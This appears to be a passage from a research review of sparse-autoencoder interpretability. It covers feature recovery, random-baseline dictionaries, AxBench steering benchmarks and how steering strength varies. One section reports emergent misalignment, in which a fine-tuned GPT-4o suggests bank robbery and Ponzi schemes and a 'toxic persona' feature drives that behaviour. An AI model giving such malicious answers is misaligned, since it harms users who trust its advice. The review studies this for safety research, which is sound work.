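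In the poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) were inert, compared with 2 (9%) in the good one. The paper's abstract says that the 77% had passed a cosine similarity of 0.90, the usual threshold for recovery. But the 22 matched features were the closest matches to the true features, whether or not they met that threshold, and the main text identifies only one of the 17 inert features as meeting it. Autoencoders trained with the poor setting recovered only 11% of the true features on average by that standard, so most of the 17 were probably bad matches.

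Bal later retrained both autoencoders with a fully reproducible procedure. This time, 18 features in the poor dictionary met the threshold, and 3 of them (17%) were inert. In the good dictionary, all 22 features met it, and 2 were inert, both with a similarity above 0.999.

These near-perfect matches arise because the matching rule ignores sign. The toy network stored some true features as pairs of opposite directions, as in the toy models of superposition. The autoencoder learned one direction for each pair, but a feature's activation can't be negative, so the learned feature fires for only one of the two true features, even though the rule matches it to both. All the inert features in the second experiment were matched this way, and a rule that counted the sign would have rejected them.

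The experiment still shows that a decoder direction alone does not indicate when a feature fires. It also shows that the effects of ablation and steering can differ. Pushing one of these silent features in the negative direction strongly raised the true feature that it had failed to detect.

These experiments don't establish how often this happens in language models. The toy data had few true features, and Bal tested them one at a time, with a single training run per autoencoder in the second experiment. In a check on GPT-2 Small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching feature, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and 1 of those 7 features never fired on the test prompts. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate.

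### Dictionaries with random parts

If swap tests measure whether a dictionary has found the model's own features, a dictionary that has learned none of them should fail. Korznikov and colleagues tested this prediction after a synthetic experiment gave them reason to doubt the usual scores.

The synthetic data had 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features and the correct L0. When some true features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all among the most common. When every true feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but a batch TopK autoencoder had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200.

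Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because their true features occurred independently. But their feature directions may be more crowded than those in a language model's activations, which would make them harder to tell apart. By the formula for random directions, each true feature has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.40. Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the closest neighbours would have a similarity of only about 0.10. The 7–9% therefore isn't an estimate for real dictionaries.

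For real activations, the researchers trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three baselines that each had a random part:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
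- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The table gives results for batch TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one feature.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
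|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On RAVEL, the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.73 and the trained dictionary scored 0.72. This is a tie, because scores varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between training runs. The soft-frozen baseline also came close to the trained dictionary on label scores. On probing, the best baseline was the frozen decoder, at 0.69, so no single baseline matched the trained dictionary on everything.

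The two stricter baselines did clearly worse on RAVEL, scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 in the main experiments, close to the averages in the table. Since an intervention that does nothing scores about 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained dictionary's gain, and the frozen encoder about two-thirds. Some of the shortfall may come from their worse reconstructions, which could disturb attributes that should stay fixed.

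The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value $r$ can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ and $u$ have length 1 and $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training is free to choose $u$. A decoder direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that the model uses, compared with about 0.10 for the closest of 73,728 random ones. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of matching a given true feature exactly. That is correct, but a swap that moves many features at once may not need exact matches, because their random parts can partly cancel while the learned parts add up.

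Results with tighter limits support this reading. With a required similarity of 0.90, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.44 with its target, and the RAVEL score was 0.71. At 0.95, it can reach 0.31, and the score was 0.68. When the directions could not move at all, the score was about 0.55. The score therefore falls slowly as the limit tightens, then more sharply when the directions can no longer learn.

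The tie also comes from the one setting where trained dictionaries do well. At layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, trained and baseline dictionaries all scored between 0.48 and 0.53. Baselines match trained dictionaries there because almost none of either kind scores higher than leaving the model unchanged. Across all settings, the trained dictionary scored significantly higher than a baseline on RAVEL in 20 of 30 comparisons.

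The tie shows that a good RAVEL score doesn't prove that individual features point in the right directions. A dictionary can reach the same score with directions that remain mostly random, as long as training can adjust them a little and a mask can choose among them. The tie doesn't show that trained autoencoders learn nothing, and it doesn't weaken the evidence from ablations that beat matched controls. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design, and consider clearly beating them better evidence that the design has learned real features.

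## How well does turning up a feature steer a model?

Ablation and swapping test whether a model uses a feature. Controlling a model requires picking a feature by its label, turning it up, and getting text that includes the concept but still answers the user. Golden Gate Claude came close to this with one hand-picked feature out of millions. In January 2025, the AxBench benchmark tested hundreds of features, and turning them up worked much worse than telling the model to mention the concept. Researchers have since argued over whether the problem is the features or how people label, select and tune them.

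### What AxBench measured

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They took 500 concepts for each layer from the public labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they gave the model ten everyday instructions and added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction while it answered. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best for each concept using five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

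A language model acted as the judge. It rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept was present ($C$), whether the response was related to the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

and is 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same ratings, give examples. They turned up a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. That response got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5.

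A response without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the averages give a rough range for how often steering worked at all. Features averaged 0.165, so between 8% and 17% of their responses avoided a zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, so at least 45% of its responses did.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

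| Method | How it represents the concept | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Further training of a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference vector | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
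| Feature chosen by its label | The feature's encoder and decoder directions | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | The same, for the feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | The direction that best separates the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting also improved with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller model to almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the scores for features stayed the same. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unfair comparison, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That objection doesn't apply to the difference vector, which takes only a subtraction to compute and still outperformed the features. However, it needed 144 labelled examples for each concept, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without any.

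The last two rows of the table show that a direction can be good for recognising a concept but bad for producing it, whether or not it comes from an autoencoder. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a better feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering didn't improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the features did.

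A low steering score has several possible causes. The label may misdescribe the feature, or the feature may have little effect on what the model writes. Any strength high enough to bring in the concept may also damage the answer, since stronger steering always lowered the instruction rating. Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

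### Features that detect and features that produce

In the first reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) focus on how features are chosen. They argue that people choose features by the texts that activate them, even though those texts are weak evidence of how the features affect the output. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

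Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most directly. To find these, they multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. The input score compares this list, $\ell$, with the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, $T$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

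For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly. They then take the token from $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, its support is

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p.$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature turned up minus $P$ without it. The vocabulary is so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top, so the score is roughly how much turning up the feature raises the probability of one of its own words.

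Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference. The first, in layer 8, fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up high made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was turned up, the model continued "She saw" with a description of a messy-haired girl in a crowd.

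Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often produced words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write about lenses.

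Dropping features with low output scores raised the number of promoted tokens per steered passage from about 0.5 to more than 1, while dropping random features didn't help. This result is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. AxBench is a better test, where the judge checks the steered text for the concept in the public label. The table shows the AxBench results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B.

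| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing their filtered features with AxBench's figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

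The rest of the difference comes from how the two groups ran the test. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's three ratings, then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five responses, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose one fluent response includes the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept. AxBench scores both 0. Averaging first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.2, even though neither response both includes the concept and follows the instruction. Averaging first never gives a lower score, so it probably explains some of the rise in the unfiltered scores. Arad and colleagues also used a different judge and different instructions.

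Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test, because each concept belongs to one feature. The filtered scores therefore cover fewer concepts than the LoRA and ReFT-r1 scores, which cover all 500. The output score takes little compute and is a useful warning that a feature won't steer, but it doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose only feature has a low output score.

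### Do better labels mean better steering?

If steering depends on what a feature does to the output, a dictionary with clear labels may not be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 autoencoders, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each set covered five architectures at six levels of sparsity, with L0 from about 50 to 820. For 100 features from each autoencoder, they measured how well the labels predicted activation and how well the features steered under AxBench's rules.

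Kendall's rank correlation between the autoencoders' label scores and their steering performance was 0.298. This is the share of autoencoder pairs in which the one with the better label score also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The two rankings agreed for about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so label scores only weakly predict steering performance.

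Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose features. The output score requires a feature to promote its own list of words. Their criterion, the change in token confidence, requires only that turning the feature up changes how sure the model is of its next token. For the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, they define

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j.$$

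Despite its name, a lower value means that the model is more certain. They used $k = 1$, which worked best. Turning up a feature changes the value by −1.39 if it raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.2 to 0.8, and by +1.39 if it lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.2. They looked for features that cause large changes in either direction.

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
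|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports that selection by token confidence improves on selection by output score by 52.52%, but this figure is a difference in percentage points. Selection by token confidence raised the original score by 127.6% on average, and selection by output score raised it by 75.1%. Dividing the scores in the table gives an improvement of about 30%, ranging from 13% for Gemma 2 9B to 41% for Gemma 2 2B.

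Even the 30% may be too high. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder, some with five features or fewer, and kept the subset that steered best. Luck affects which of several small subsets scores best, so the best score usually overstates how well that subset steers. They matched the size of the subsets for the output score, but that doesn't correct for choosing a subset by its result.

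After this selection, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict steering among the features that steer best. Their test supports this only indirectly, because it compares the steering of the selected features with the average label score of their whole dictionary. Scores from a handful of features are also noisy, and noise alone would weaken any correlation.

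A simpler experiment supports their view better. They steered with only the top 10% of features by label score. The average steering score fell by 35% for Gemma 2 2B and 19% for Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% for Qwen. One feature that fires on the symbol for pi had a perfect label score and a steering score of 0.

The examples of the opposite case are less convincing. A feature labelled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts" had a label score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. Almost any sentence contains such words, so a judge could find the concept in unsteered text. Because AxBench doesn't subtract the unsteered model's score, a vague label can raise the steering score while lowering the label score. This may explain some of the gap between interpretability and steering.

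### Labels, selection or tuning?

In the most recent of the three replies, from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the feature labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions about subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and tag them with topics like "baseball". They matched a feature to a tag if the feature fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely fired in other posts.

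They measured the match with a version of F1 that changes the weight of false alarms:

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts that carry the tag, and they set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so this version scores every tag as if one post in a thousand carried it. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so each false alarm counts about ten times. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

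Researchers steered Gemma 2 9B at two layers, using 20 instructions and 20 strengths for each feature. For several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The gap between features and prompting mostly closed on the rating for the concept alone, so the remaining difference must lie largely in how well the steered model still writes and follows instructions.

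Wu and colleagues had already chosen a separate strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing one for each feature as a departure from it. Tuning the strength doesn't explain the gain, because when they steered with 100 random features and the features' old public labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench.

Feature selection explains part of the result. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the old labels, the features they selected steered better than random ones, even without the output score. The output score made only a modest difference in their full method. This is surprising given the work of Arad and colleagues, because it means that choosing features by when they fire can work.

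New labels account for more of the gain, but they helped prompting too, probably because a topic like "baseball" is easier to include in an answer than a typical automatic label. LoRA might also have done better on forum tags, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench, which used the old labels as its concepts. This weakens the comparison with LoRA. Their results show that features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that they match LoRA on the same concepts.

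AxBench had already tried choosing features with labelled examples, without success. Jørgensen and Hansen probably got better results because they could keep the 50 best matches and discard the rest, whereas AxBench needed a feature for every concept on its list. Jørgensen and Hansen's method is useful for finding out which concepts a dictionary can steer a model towards. It is less useful to someone who starts with a particular concept, because the dictionary may have no good feature for it.

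Jørgensen and Hansen also disagree with Wang and colleagues about sparsity. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between label scores and steering fell as dictionaries became less sparse, from 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 to 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. Jørgensen and Hansen compared very sparse dictionaries, with an L0 of about 10, with less sparse ones and found little difference in how well the selected features steered.

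These findings can both be true. Wang and colleagues measured whether dictionaries with better labels steer better than others of equal sparsity, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the best-matched features in a dictionary steer. A less sparse dictionary could have label scores that are a poor guide to how well its average feature steers and still contain 50 features that steer well. The evidence for a trend is also weak, because Wang and colleagues had only 15 autoencoders at each sparsity level, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 was clearly above zero.

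There are two other reasons to be cautious about the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with dictionaries from Llama Scope, where removing single-word features also had little lasting effect. The judge also makes mistakes that lower the scores of features that do work. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a feature labelled "training", the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

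### Choosing features by their effects

Outside AxBench, the clearest successes come from studies that started with a behaviour and searched for features that change it. The best-known study is of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts giving malicious answers on other topics too. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

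Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran the original model and the misaligned versions on 44 prompts and recorded the average activation of every feature.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most.
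3. They turned up each of these in the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment, at strengths that made no more than 10% of the responses incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activate these ten features to work out what they represent.

The strongest feature was named "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers. Turning it down suppressed misalignment in models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

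The first effect alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers had selected the ten features for causing misalignment, and pushing a model hard in one of a thousand directions may well produce bad behaviour. The second is much stronger evidence, because they hadn't chosen the features for repairing a misaligned model, and a direction unrelated to the cause would be unlikely to repair one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* applies the same two-way test to open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

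The study selected this feature by its effect and used the label only afterwards, to explain it, whereas AxBench starts with a label and tests whether the feature steers the model as the label describes. The study is good evidence that some features control important behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found this one by searching 2.1 million labels.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) automates this kind of search. It records how strongly each feature fires while the model generates its answers, and correlates this with whether the answers are correct. It then turns up the features with the highest correlations by their average activation on correct answers. Unlike most steering experiments, this keeps the strength of each feature within the range it reaches in normal use. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general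 knowledge, HarmBench measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

| Method | MMLU | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| One feature | 53.0 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| One feature per layer | 55.5 | 73.8 | 40.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 | – | 47.0 |

Steering with a single feature had almost no effect. With one feature per layer, the model refused far more harmful requests and matched fine-tuning on MMLU, while a smaller share of its changed answers became wrong. Random features didn't produce these gains. But its mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs, so steering must have badly damaged the model in at least one of them.

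Cho, Wu and Koshiyama conclude that steering amplifies what the model can already do, and the gains don't seem to reflect new knowledge. Many of the features selected for multiple-choice tests concern the format of the answer, and accuracy stayed below 4% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions without answer options. The results are also weak evidence about any one feature, because they depend on turning up features in every layer at once.

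In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used neither labels nor a judge to test the link between what activates a feature and what the feature does. They trained autoencoders on a model that plans a car's path for the next five seconds from a camera image, the car's recent motion and its intended route. They edited the images to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and left the other inputs unchanged, so the features that changed most were responding to the edit. In a separate test, they took the scenes in which each of these features was most active, turned the feature up, and measured how much the planned braking changed.

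If a feature that responds to a stop sign also helps cause the car to stop, turning it up should increase braking, and turning up a feature that the stop sign suppresses should reduce it. The effect was in the predicted direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the size of the response and the size of the effect was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. The relation is positive for all three kinds of edit, but far too weak to predict what a particular feature will do. Gagvani and colleagues measured only planned paths, so the experiment does not show how a moving car would behave once the steered plan began to change what its camera sees.

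## Does a feature have the same effect in every context and at every strength?

A steering score is an average over prompts, so a feature can score well even if its effects differ quite a bit between prompts. To control a model with a feature, a researcher needs to know what turning it up will do on a new prompt, how far to turn it up, and what else will change.

### The shape of a feature's effects

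*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested whether a feature has a consistent effect by removing it in many contexts and comparing how the output changed. For each context $c$ in which the feature fires, the researchers ablated it from the autoencoder's reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B and recorded the change in the logits as a vector, $\Delta_c$, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. At the layer where the feature is removed, the change always lies along its decoder direction. Later layers combine that change with the rest of the text, so $\Delta_c$ can point in a different direction each time. The researchers collected these vectors from up to 64 contexts per feature, scaled each to length 1, and classified the shape of the cloud of points they formed.

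They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features for layer 12 (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka), and took features from five tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence copying | Find an earlier run of random words and repeat the word that followed it | "attorney impair georgia all berry" → "enlarged" |
| Word content | Give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | "smell" and "produce" → "find" |
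| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about invented categories | "Every storpist is a" → "stopin" |
| Translation | Follow the prompt's format and translate a new word | "apple" → "Apfel" |
| RAVEL | Recall which country a city is in | Paris → France |

The researchers distinguish two roles for features. A value-like feature carries fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris is relevant whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on content the prompt supplies. In sequence copying, it might help the model repeat the next word, whatever that word is. The terms come from programming, where a pointer records where a value is stored.

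They classed features as pointer-like if they were active at the final token on at least 90% of a task's examples. This gave between 4 and 78 features per task and dictionary, including some from translation, which also needs stored knowledge. Removing these same sets lowered accuracy more than removing matched controls did. For value-like features, they used the trained mask from SAEBench's version of RAVEL, which selected 2,828 features from the TopK dictionary and 12,900 from the ReLU one. The ReLU set is about a fifth of the dictionary, so many of its features may have little to do with countries.

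They sorted the clouds into five main shapes:

- **One direction:** the effects are nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80 between pairs.
- **One axis, both signs:** the effects lie along one line but point opposite ways in different contexts.
- **Several directions:** the contexts fall into groups, each with its own direction.
- **Low-dimensional:** the effects, or their deviations from the average, mostly fit in a space of at most eight dimensions.
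- **Diffuse:** the effects spread over many dimensions.

The table gives the percentage of features with each shape. It excludes value-like features with too little evidence to classify, such as those with fewer than eight usable contexts.

| Shape | Pointer-like, all dictionaries | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
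| One axis, both signs | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Several directions | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Low-dimensional | 1.3 | 14.0 | 36.3 | 30.3 |
| Diffuse | 31.0 | 24.1 | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| No shape fitted | 66.5 | 61.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 |

Only 25 of 10,632 value-like features and 3 of 239 pointer-like features had a single consistent effect. The 239 includes some features more than once because they were selected for several tasks. Value-like features differ from pointer-like ones mainly in how often their effects are low-dimensional.

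Part of that difference may come from the number of contexts. Value-like features needed only eight contexts, while pointer-like features fired on nearly every example and would usually have had the full 64. Any eight vectors fit in eight dimensions, so a feature with eight unrelated effects could pass the test for low-dimensional structure. The researchers label results from fewer than 32 contexts exploratory but include them in the table.

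### Why a feature can matter and still not steer

The copying task shows how a feature can affect the answer on every prompt without raising the logits of the same words each time. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the logit of whichever word the model should copy and changes nothing else. Removing it lowers the logit of "enlarged" on one prompt and of "find" on another, and these two changes are perpendicular. Averaged over 64 prompts with 64 different answers, removing the feature lowers each answer's logit by only about 0.05, even though it lowers the correct answer's logit by 3 on every prompt.

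Even a feature that represents a fact can affect the output in several ways. The researchers suggest that removing a feature for France might make the model more likely to name other countries in one sentence and other languages in another. Such a feature has a structured effect, but turning it up may also change related answers that the researcher wanted to leave alone.

However, a feature can steer reliably even if its effects on the logits are inconsistent. A feature that made a model answer in French would promote different words on different prompts, so its effects might well count as diffuse in this analysis, even if the model switched to French every time. The study also removed features at their ordinary strength, while steering usually applies them much more strongly. The results are good evidence against treating a feature as a fixed push towards certain words, but weaker evidence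 about whether a feature can produce a consistent behaviour.

### Between no effect and broken text

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the release of Golden Gate Claude, was an early measurement of the usable range of strengths. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed relatively high between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers called this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that all 29 features shared it. If the factors use the same scale as the earlier work on the Golden Gate feature, that feature's strength of 10 was well outside the range.

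*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that this result shows only where steering does little damage. Steering with a feature that barely affects the model would also leave accuracy intact. A usable range of steering strengths also needs a lower limit, where the intended effect begins.

That lower limit differs between features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) selected features that fired more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that changed the model's output when turned up. For each feature, they then measured the smallest of eight strengths, from 0.25 to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

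| Model and layer | Features | Never reached the threshold | Median strength for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | 5 |

In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the steering strength needed to reach the threshold ranged from 2 to 10 across features, so a setting that works for one feature may do nothing with another. Khan and colleagues could partly predict the order of these strengths from how close each feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546. But they didn't steer with random directions for comparison, so reaching the threshold doesn't establish that a feature is specifically about refusal. Their keyword-based classifier also detected only 57.5% of refusals.

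As steering strength increases, success typically rises and then falls. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that the number of answers revised by steering had roughly a single peak. Beyond that peak, steering could prevent the model from responding normally. In some experiments, the researchers rejected the most effective strength because it did worse on checks for side effects.

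A feature's effect can also change in kind as the steering strength increases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Judging by the examples that activated it most strongly, the feature seemed to represent a chatbot's disclaimers that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, about a third of the average length of an activation vector, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher rather than produce more disclaimers. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared.

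Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so the change was partly the text breaking down. A feature of Gemma 2 2B is a clearer example. When the researchers turned it down by 200, the model replaced its disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text passed all their coherence checks. Such switches may be uncommon, or hard to separate from damage to the text. The researchers found no other coherent switch among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features they tested, because the text had already degraded by the time its style changed.

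Common checks can miss this damage. At some strengths, the usual tests for loops and very short answers flagged no text, even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Khan and colleagues used similar tests and also discarded text to which the unsteered model gave a very low probability, but repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can pass that check too. Some of the refusals they counted may therefore come from text that was already deteriorating.

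Steering strengths are also hard to carry over from one study to another. Khan and colleagues, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, both describe adding a multiple of a decoder direction at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. One study typically used a multiple of 3 and the other used multiples up to 400, so the two studies presumably scaled the directions differently.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

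Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B with public dictionaries from Llama Scope. At first they succeeded. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they turned the feature up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. They then looked at less carefully chosen features.

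One feature in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature turned down it wrote "casket". Similarly, a feature labelled as about Morocco fires on "morsel" and "morals".

The coffin example is better evidence against automatic labels than against steering, because the feature did what its activations would suggest and only the label was wrong. The feature was also in layer 29, near the end of the 32-layer model, where we would expect features that promote particular tokens.

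Their other tests reveal problems that a better label might not fix. For each of the five features in layer 18 with labels about coffee, the researchers wrote ten phrases that matched the label, such as "Urban roast bar" for a feature about cafés. Only two of the five sets of phrases activated their intended feature more than the other four features, so the labels would be little help in choosing between them. A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", didn't fire on the word "coffee" alone but did fire after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

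Small changes in strength also had odd results. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model changed its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it chose tennis only at 2. With a feature for the health effects of coffee, the model named coffee at 5, but at 6 it named hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to fail.

Each of these is a single continuation of up to 70 tokens, generated with one random seed. When a model samples words, a slight change in the probabilities can switch "baseball" to "soccer" by chance. The researchers would have to generate many continuations at each strength to show that the output regularly changes to soccer before it changes to tennis. They present their cases as warnings rather than estimates of how often steering fails, and argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use the method for safety.

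### What else changes

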